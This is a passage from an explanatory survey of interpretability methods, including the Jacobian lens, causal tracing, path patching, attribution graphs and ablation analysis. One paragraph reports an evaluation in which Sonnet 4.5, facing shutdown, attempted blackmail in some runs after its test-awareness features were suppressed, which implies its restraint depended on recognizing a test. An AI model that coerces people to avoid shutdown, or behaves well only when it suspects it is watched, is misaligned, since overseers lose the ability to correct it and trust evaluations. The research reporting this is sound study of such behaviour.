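Here the subscripts on E show what it averages over, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The magnitude a(v) is the average size of the effect. Lag coherence, ρ_τ, is 1 if the effect is the same at every later position and falls toward 0 if effects at different positions cancel. Context coherence, ρ_c, measures agreement between contexts in the same way. Multiplying the three cancels the denominators and leaves the strength of v in the lens:

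‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The table applies this to three directions whose effect is a single number, measured one and two tokens later in two contexts.

| Direction | Effects in context 1 | Effects in context 2 | a | ρ_τ | ρ_c | Strength in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes between positions | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverses between contexts | 2, 2 | −2, −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

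The magnitude is closely related to the finite-time Lyapunov exponents of the previous section. Because of the other two factors, a direction can grow across layers without being prominent in the lens.

The formula also accounts for some of Gurnee and colleagues' results. They found that small sets of lens vectors never explained more than 10 percent of the variance in the model's states. None of the three factors depends on how much the states vary along a direction, so a strong lens direction can account for very little of that variance. In another experiment, the model copied a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, and "orange" appeared in the readout in the middle of the word "crookedly". Ostrow and colleagues attribute this to lag coherence, since a topic the model is concentrating on affects many positions similarly.

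The formula is an identity, so it holds for any network, but its usefulness depends on whether trained models contain directions that score high on all three factors. Ostrow and colleagues took the strongest directions of the averaged matrix at the middle layer of four open models and measured the factors on new text. All three declined steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest, and the lens directions were consistently more coherent than random ones. Standard methods that select directions for high variance or slow change gave much less orderly results, although the highest-variance directions in Qwen3-14B matched the lens in magnitude after the fifth direction. The lens has an advantage because its directions maximize the product of the factors by definition, but the results on new text show that this property carries over to other contexts.

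In a smaller experiment, where the researchers could predict the lens's ranking in advance, they trained a two-layer transformer on symbols that occasionally revealed three hidden values, each moving around a ring. When the values differed only in how long they persisted, the lens ranked the longest-lasting one highest. In another version, each ring had eight places, and the values moved zero, two or four places per token. Faster movement makes effects at different positions cancel, so the theory predicts a lower rank. The lens gave the predicted order in every training run at the first layer and in all but one at the second.

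The third factor was harder to control. When a symbol's meaning depended on the symbol before it, the lens still ranked the hidden values in the predicted order, but the results were noisier. For a value whose symbol was reversed half the time, the theory predicts a context coherence of 0, but the transformer's was much higher. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to handle even context-dependent information in a context-independent way.

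The theory also suggests looking for effects the ordinary lens suppresses by multiplying each effect by a wave of chosen frequency before averaging over positions. The highest frequency reverses the sign of every other effect, so the effects of the second direction in the table become 3 and 1, which average to 2, while those of the steady direction become 1 and −1, which average to 0. In the small transformer, changing the frequency picked out hidden values that moved at different speeds. A similar lens for a language model might reveal grammatical information that changes from word to word.

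### Objections and replies

Ostrow and colleagues warn that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. For example, a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right each preserve the length of every vector, but the average of their matrices sends every vector to zero. In the four open models, the singular values of the average differed visibly from those of individual Jacobians. The lens therefore predicts poorly how a change will spread on a particular prompt. It can still suggest a direction worth testing, because a swap runs the real network with all its nonlinearities. Gurnee and colleagues also found that averaging over only ten texts was enough to beat the two older lenses, and that freezing the attention weights or changing which later positions to include made little difference overall.

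The theory explains what the average favours, but not fully why the listed words are so often meaningful. Ostrow and colleagues analyse the matrix's directions, while Gurnee and colleagues often describe a state with a small set of token vectors. Each token's lens vector mixes many of these directions, weighted by their strength and by how well their effects match that token.

Another weakness is that the lens has vectors only for single tokens. "Blackmail" appears as the fragment "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. This limitation may also affect the interventions. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another in 16 kinds of question, the answer implied by the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words never succeeded.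 The model may handle small numbers outside the directions the lens can find, or represent them in directions that do not match their tokens.

To handle longer words, they built a "template lens." For each of about 12,700 words, they averaged the model's states at the end of passages that the word would naturally continue, then adjusted each average to separate it from those of the other words. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the first fragments of the names did not. On two-step questions, the template lens worked about equally well for short and long words. However, it relies on correlations instead of propagated effects, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer too early.

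Outside reviewers disagree about how much the lens adds. Nanda considers it strong evidence that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but expects it to miss some concepts and get others wrong. He thinks the lens is more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. The essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* objects that the whole study rests on this one method.

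For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. Gurnee and colleagues checked this order by activation patching, using average differences between states instead of lens vectors. Changing the 21 altered the answer only around 71 percent of the way through the model, changing the 42 did so around 79 percent, and changing the 49 did so only in the last few layers. This order matched the lens readout, though the test covered only one kind of calculation.

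Interventions on generated text are harder to interpret. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the lens vectors for "fake", "fictional" and related words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent. They conclude that recognizing the test had helped prevent blackmail. Nanda replies that suppression may have just stopped the model from writing those words, which would change the rest of its reasoning. He still expects some real effect, because without suppression the model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

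The study also compares the lens directions to a "global workspace", a proposed basis of consciousness in the brain, but Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) states that the experiments do not show that Claude has experiences.

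## Tracing a change through layers and along paths

To find the route a change takes through a network on a particular prompt, researchers intervene at many sites in turn, or let the change through one connection while blocking the others. An averaged Jacobian does not show this route.

### Causal mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language models. The treatment is a change to the text, and the mediator is a neuron or an attention head.

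In their example, a model is given "The nurse said that" and assigns "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the relative change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps "nurse" in the text but gives a neuron the value it had for "man". If the ratio then rises, the neuron carries information about gender to the output.

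Much of the effect passed through a small share of the components. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the models are nonlinear.

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used mediation analysis to find where a model recalls a fact. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle", the method needs three kinds of run.

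1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt, and the researchers record every state.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. **Restored run.** They repeat the corrupted run, but put back the clean state at one token position and one layer. Later layers are free to react.

The score for that position and layer is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the third step at every layer and token position produces a map of these scores.

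Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. Restoring states in the last layers at the prompt's final token also had strong effects, as expected.

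Meng and colleagues then held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values while restoring a clean state. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, but states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Information restored in the lowest layers must therefore pass through the MLPs between the lowest and higher layers to affect the answer.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject of a prompt, and used this idea to build an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME changes the weights of one MLP so that the model associates the subject with a new answer. The method worked well, which seemed to confirm the conclusion about where facts are recalled.

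The map depends on the type of corruption. Zhang and Nanda found a much weaker peak with matched words than with noise. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses the noise-based procedure, applying it to models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, and reports the recovered probability as a percentage of the probability the noise removed.

### Where a fact passes and where an edit works

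If the map shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they used ROME to edit one layer at a time, measured the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise, and compared that fraction with the tracing effect at the same layer.

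At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

These figures alone could be misleading, because ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these conditions, the layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, the goal that most resembles causal tracing.

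Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because information accumulates in the residual stream over many layers. On this account, causal tracing shows where a state carries information that can restore the answer, while editing shows where a new signal can control it. The tracing results were still useful because they drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. The evidence comes from short factual prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

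### Removing a visual cue layer by layer

Local replacement can also show how long an effect remains tied to where it entered the network. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) studied this in image classifiers that rely on misleading cues. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land, so a classifier may learn to judge the bird by its background.

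Wang and Lu pair each image with a version that lacks the cue and run the classifier on both. At a chosen layer, they replace the states at the cue's location with the states from the cue-free run, then let the remaining layers compute the answer. They repeat this separately at every layer and calculate two scores:

locality = Σ(cue locations) ‖δ(u)‖ / Σ(all locations) ‖δ(u)‖

withdrawability = (z − z_replaced) / (z − z_without)

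Here δ(u) is the difference between the two runs' states at location u, z is the logit of the class predicted for the original image, z_replaced is that logit after the replacement, and z_without is that logit for the cue-free image. Suppose the logit is 8 with the cue and 5 without it. A replacement that lowers it to 5.6 has a withdrawability of 0.8, so it undoes most of the cue's effect, while one that lowers it only to 7.7 has a withdrawability of 0.1.

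Locality usually fell first. The differences spread to other locations, but replacing the states at the original location still undid much of the effect. Withdrawability then dropped. Wang and Lu call the point at which it stays low "evidence lock-in". The table gives results for a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). UrbanCars is a second dataset, in which the misleading cues are the background and an object beside the car.

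| Dataset and network | Locality fell first | Stable lock-in | Median lock-in depth, as a share of all layers | Best correction came before lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 | 88.2% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 | 91.0% |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 | 83.4% |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 | 86.7% |

In Waterbirds, the cue is the entire background, so after lock-in its influence must reach the output through the bird's locations or through a token that has no location. The effect can still be reversed after lock-in, because replacing the states at every location would produce the cue-free answer.

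For vision transformers, the architecture may explain part of the result. If the network computes its answer from a single global token, replacing image tokens after the last layer cannot change the answer, so withdrawability must reach zero by that point. It usually falls well before then, which is more informative. ResNet-50 instead averages over all locations, so its similar lock-in depths are stronger evidence that the cue's influence spreads.

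Wang and Lu also trained a module to rebuild cue-free states at a layer chosen for each image. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 93.8 percent, compared with 91.4 percent using the best single layer for all images. On UrbanCars, the figures were 77.3 and 73.9 percent. The module needs a mask showing where the cue is, which limits its use when nobody has identified the cue.

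Tracing predicted where to intervene much better here than in Hase and colleagues' study of factual editing. A likely reason is that the measurement and the correction here are nearly the same operation. Both replace states at the cue's location, whereas Hase and colleagues compared restoring states with editing weights.

### Path patching

Replacing a component's output changes everything downstream that depends on it. Path patching sends the change along only one connection, from a sender, the component whose output changes, to a receiver, the component whose response is being studied. The procedure for attention heads uses an original prompt and a contrasting one, and has four steps.

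1. Run the model on both prompts and record the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the contrasting prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, recompute the MLPs, and record the input that arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after the receiver react.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the reference run.

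Suppose a sender a feeds a receiver r directly, through another head b, and also feeds the output y:

b = a/2

r = a + b

y = r + a

With a = 4, the other values are b = 2, r = 6 and y = 10. On the contrasting prompt a is 0, and using that value everywhere lowers y to 0. To patch only the direct connection from a to r, we hold b at 2 and keep a at 4 in the formula for y. Then r = 0 + 2 = 2 and y = 2 + 4 = 6, so this path accounts for a drop of 4. The path through b accounts for a drop of 2, and the direct connection from a to y accounts for 4. The three drops add up to 10 because every step is linear.

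When the receiver is the set of output logits, path patching measures a direct effect. "Direct" here means only that the change passes through no other attention head on the way, since the steps above let it pass through MLPs. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey of interpretability methods, notes that path patching can show how components affect one another. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to arbitrary sets of paths.

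### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to map the GPT-2 small circuit mentioned earlier. In one example, the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3 percent of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The contrasting prompts keep the grammar but use three unrelated names, so there is no repeated name to rule out.

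Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backward. They found the heads that directly affect the output, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. For each affected head, they could patch the queries, keys or values separately. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values determine what it copies. They sorted 26 heads into seven groups.

| Heads | What they do | Main evidence |
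|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Copy "Mary" to the final position | Patching their path to the logits sharply lowers the logit difference. In a separate copying test, the name they read was among their five top outputs over 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head. |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to | Patching their path to the logits raises the logit difference. They passed the copying test 98% of the time with the sign of their output reversed. |
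| S-inhibition heads | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" | Patching their path to the name movers' queries lowers the logit difference and shifts attention from "Mary" to the first "John". |
| Duplicate token heads | Signal that "John" has appeared before | They affect the S-inhibition heads' values and attend from the second "John" to the first. They also attend to repeated tokens in random text. |
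| Induction heads | Provide the same signal by another route | They affect the S-inhibition heads' values and attend from the second "John" to the word after the first. |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about "John" to the word after it | They affect the induction heads' keys and attend mainly to the preceding token. |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name when researchers disable the name movers | Their direct effect on the logits appears in path patching after that removal. |

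In an ordinary run, the early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads carry this information from the second "John" to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the name movers' attention to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it.

To test whether the signal contained the repeated name or its position, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from altered sentences. Changing the position signal lowered the logit difference by at least 88 percent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8 percent of that effect. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name first occurred.

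To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with an average over the contrasting prompts. The circuit kept 87 percent of the original logit difference. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the full model about as closely, so this result alone can't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

They therefore added a test of completeness. If C is the circuit, M the model and F the average logit difference, then removing any set of heads K from both should leave them similar:

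|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

The circuit passed for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets with gaps as large as 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. The full model must therefore contain other components that can contribute to the task. Wang and colleagues also left MLPs out of the circuit, although GPT-2 small could not do the task when they disabled all the MLPs after the first layer.

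The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. Inserting another mention of "John" instead gave 0.4 percent, so an extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

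The task is still a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the answer is a single token and researchers can compare new results with the known circuit.

### Attribution graphs

An attention head or an MLP can do many unrelated things, so a circuit made of such large parts leaves much unexplained. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method for tracing paths between smaller units called features. A feature is active on few inputs, and researchers can often describe it in words, such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

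The first step is to train a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the original MLP outputs while keeping few features active. With the largest transcoder in place of its MLPs, an 18-layer test model made the same top prediction as the original model on half of a varied set of prompts.

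Since half the predictions still differ, Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement for each prompt. They add the difference between the real and reconstructed MLP outputs as error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns and the denominators used in normalization. The adjusted model gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

These frozen values make the direct connections between features linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

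A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activity and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes between them, through the residual stream and the frozen attention. If a source has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5, its edge is 1.5. The target's total input, before its activation function, is the sum of its incoming edges. A full graph may have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. Typically this leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour that the graph explains.

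An attribution graph is exact only for the adjusted replacement model on the original prompt. The original model may reach the same output by another mechanism and respond differently to changes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a set of predictions and test them by changing feature activations in the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features joined a path from "capital" and led to "say Austin". The graph also had a shortcut from "Dallas" toward "Austin" that bypassed "Texas".

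To test the two-step path, the team suppressed groups of features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal activity. Suppressing "Dallas" lowered the activity of the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital". Suppressing "capital" lowered "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". They then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", so the later computation used the state to find its capital.

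Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required much stronger activation, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the computation. The stronger activation makes those trials weaker evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour.

The method holds features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which prevents knock-on effects before that point. Direct effects on features in those earlier layers therefore match the graph automatically and don't count as confirmation. Only later effects can disagree with the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues place the most weight on changes in the model's output.

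A graph can predict an output only loosely, as with the problem 36 + 59. Ameisen and colleagues found one path that computes the last digit of the sum and others that estimate its size. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports separate paths for the digit and the size, but not an exact rule for what happens when one is disrupted.

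### Failures and replications

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism. Error terms can carry important information that no feature describes.

Freezing attention also means that a graph can show what information moved between two positions but not why the model attended from one to the other. For instance, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the graph shows almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing attention. Their perturbation experiments can't reveal this effect either, because they also keep attention patterns fixed.

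The interpretability company Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism that other researchers had partly worked out. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a two-digit year. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

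Goodfire's transcoder had 589,824 features and matched 59 percent of the model's token predictions. The graph included features that respond to larger numbers and some that distinguish odd from even. But several behaved differently from the known neurons. One promoted large years almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even after 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14.

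Some of this mismatch may come from the choice of features. Goodfire selected them from a graph of the single prompt about 1711, whereas the 2023 study combined results from many prompts. The replication supports the view that the method can find relevant features, but it also suggests that a transcoder can divide a computation differently from the model's own neurons.

Anthropic has since released an open-source library for making these graphs, and several groups have built their own versions, according to a later review on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring model features. More implementations make the method easier to test, but they do not by themselves confirm the results for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

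### Testing a whole explanation

Path patching and attribution graphs test an explanation piece by piece. Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test all the parts of an explanation together. The researcher states which differences between inputs should matter to each component, then replaces each component's activity with its activity on another input, chosen at random from those that are equivalent under the explanation. For components that are irrelevant under the explanation, the replacement activity can come from any input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

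The test of the position signal in GPT-2 small follows the same logic on a smaller scale. If the early heads only pass on the position of the repeated name, their output from a sentence with different names in the same positions should work equally well, and it worked nearly as well. A poor score in causal scrubbing shows that the explanation leaves out something the network uses. A good score is less informative if the explanation permits few replacements. An explanation that treats no two inputs as equivalent permits no replacements, so it passes automatically.

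Interchange interventions are more demanding, because the output has to change in the way an algorithm predicts. Suppose a network receives four items and has to say whether this statement is true:

(item 1 = item 2) = (item 3 = item 4)

One possible algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and then compares the two results. For the items A, A, B, C, only the left pair matches, so the answer is "false". If the left result is replaced with the one from another input, D, E, F, F, whose left pair does not match, the two results agree and the answer becomes "true". If some part of the network stores the left result, copying that part's value from the second run into the first should also change the network's answer to "true".

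Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. When they agree on every permitted intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning it describes the same causal structure with fewer variables.

A network rarely keeps a variable in a separate set of neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ to convert the state into new coordinates, swap some of these coordinates, and convert the result back with the inverse map. Distributed alignment search, described earlier, learns a linear φ, so it searches for the variable along particular directions.

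### When the mapping is too flexible

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) points out that the definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear. It proves that with no limit on φ, essentially any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs produce different states, and that every layer has states leading to each possible output. The network must also have enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

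Since each state identifies its input, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. For any combination of swapped values, it can put the network in a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The agreement then comes from the map and is not evidence of how the network normally computes.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On the equality task, linear maps fitted the first layers of a small network well and the third layer poorly, which would suggest that the result for each pair was available only in the early layers. Flexible nonlinear maps fitted every layer nearly perfectly, and their accuracy exceeded 80 percent even in networks with random, untrained weights.

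They found the same problem in language models from the Pythia family, using the sentence task with two names. The algorithm's one internal variable recorded the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached 100 percent accuracy in untrained models that could not do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

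The trained maps could not fit an algorithm that solves the equality task by copying the first item and then computing the answer from it in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was not powerful enough here, so the theorem overstates how easily a researcher would fit an arbitrary algorithm by accident.

Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that the theorem relies on extreme overfitting and that a useful map should work on new examples. That requirement helps, but new examples of the same kind are not a strict enough test, because Sutter and colleagues already measured accuracy on held-out examples. The sentence templates or the task itself may also have to change.

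Another answer is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, and in the 410-million-parameter model the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. But this assumes that networks store variables linearly, and there is good evidence that they don't store some concepts that way. A linear search can also give misleading results. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after giving an MLP random weights.

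Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's states. A powerful enough probe can learn the task itself, so researchers compared its accuracy with its complexity or measured how easily it could memorize arbitrary labels. Sutter and colleagues note that these approaches never settled the debate about probes. For interchange interventions, a practical minimum is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores as well as the trained network, the result is not evidence that training produced the proposed algorithm.

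## Compensation, redundancy and joint perturbations

A component can contribute a lot to a network's output and still have a small ablation effect, because other components may change their contributions when it is removed. In the small network at the start, removing h1 took away a contribution of 5, but the output fell by only 1 because h2 also changed.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name movers from the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. These heads copy the correct name into the prediction, yet without them the logit difference between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The table shows how much each group of heads contributed directly to that difference.

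| Heads | Reference run | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The known backups gained 1.11 and the other heads gained 1.17, so about half of the compensation came from outside the backup group. The other heads include the negative name movers, which normally lower the right name's score and may have lowered it less. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

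### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Kevin Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in 2022, while mapping the circuit. A year later, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated a whole layer of the language model Chinchilla 7B, other layers compensated for part of the loss. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

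Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda extended the work to several model families in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and identified two partial causes. The first is the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. If removing a head shrinks the stream by 10 percent, every remaining contribution grows by about 11 percent, even though no other component has changed. The second is a small number of late MLP neurons that oppose a head's output, and do so less when the head is missing. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

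### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues looked for the backups for a given set of components. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and measures every other head u twice.

1. Ablate u in the intact model and record how the logits change.
2. Ablate S, then ablate u as well, and record the further change.

The score is the growth in the size of u's effect:

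score(u) = size(effect of u without S) − size(effect of u with S)

The size is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the reference run. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change. A head scores zero if it has the same effect with and without S, even if that effect is large.

Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can miss a backup completely. Their example has a primary path q, a backup b and an irrelevant unit n, all with the value 1, and the output

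y = q + (1 − q) × b

When q is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of b. The backup unit b and the irrelevant unit n then have the same activity, and both have a gradient of zero and an ablation effect of zero, so any score computed from these three quantities is the same for both. When q is 0, ablating b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

The proof covers only measurements of one unit at a time, so relations between units in the intact model might still reveal the backup. In GPT-2 they largely did. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers found the known backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

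| Method | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP\*, best of the attribution methods | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers | Damaged | 0.758 |
| Varying together with the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

Taking the difference between AtP\* scores in the two states gave an AUC of 0.938, so comparing the states matters more than how one measures the effect. Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight known backups ranked among the top eight heads, and six among the top twenty.

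The ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does. To test whether removing any three important heads would expose the same backups, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. With these sets as S, the AUC averaged about 0.40.

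They also tested whether the top eight heads produce the repair by removing the name movers and holding these eight heads at their reference outputs, so that the heads could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the known backups were held and 0.27 when random heads were held, though the random result varied widely.

Results beyond this circuit are weaker. In 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of attention head, the score agreed with a separate measure of repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. A researcher must also choose the primary set, so the method cannot by itself reveal a backup nobody suspected.

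### The dose axis

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that components which appear to compensate for an ablation were already responding to the ablated component in the intact model. Deleting a component gives only one point on the response curve, which can't distinguish a component that switches on from one whose response is always proportional to the intervention, so the paper varies the intervention's size.

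Take a pair of matched prompts with opposite answers, and an upstream unit, the core, with activity a on the first prompt and a′ on the second. Its midpoint and contrast are

m = (a + a′)/2

Δ = a′ − a

The midpoint is neutral because it favours neither answer. Setting the core to a value v on the first prompt then amounts to the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The dose is +1 when the core keeps its own value, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when it takes the value from the other prompt. If the activities are 4 and −2, the midpoint is 1 and the contrast is −6.

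| Core set to | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | +1 | +1/2 | 0 | −1/3 | −1 |

Setting the unit to zero therefore overshoots neutral and gives a third of the opposite signal. On the second prompt, where the unit's value is −2, the same ablation gives a dose of +1/3, leaving a third of the original signal in place. If the activities on the two prompts were 4 and 3 instead, zeroing the unit on the first prompt would give a dose of −7. Replacing the unit's value with a dataset average gives a near-neutral dose on average over many balanced pairs, but Ahmad and colleagues found individual pairs with doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

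### Counterweights and the affine law

To see how a downstream unit r responds, Ahmad and colleagues apply mirrored doses, setting the core to m − λΔ/2 on the first prompt and m + λΔ/2 on the second. Under these doses, they replace r's value on the first prompt with its value on the second. The resulting drop in the margin for the right answer is r's contribution, E.

In a linear network, E is a straight line in the dose. The core's values on the two prompts differ by −λΔ. If r reads the core with weight k, and its other inputs make its values differ by d, the total difference in r is d − kλΔ. If each unit of r adds g to the margin, then

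E(λ) = gd − gkΔ × λ = own + γλ

The constant, own, is r's contribution from its other inputs, and the slope γ is r's coupling to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call r a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if it is positive. With Δ = −6, k = −0.5, d = 1 and g = 1, the law is E = 1 − 3λ. In this case, r opposes the right answer by 2 in the reference run, supports it by 1 at neutral, and supports it by 4 after a full swap. An experimenter who saw only the first and last values might conclude that r had taken over the task, although its weights and rule never changed.

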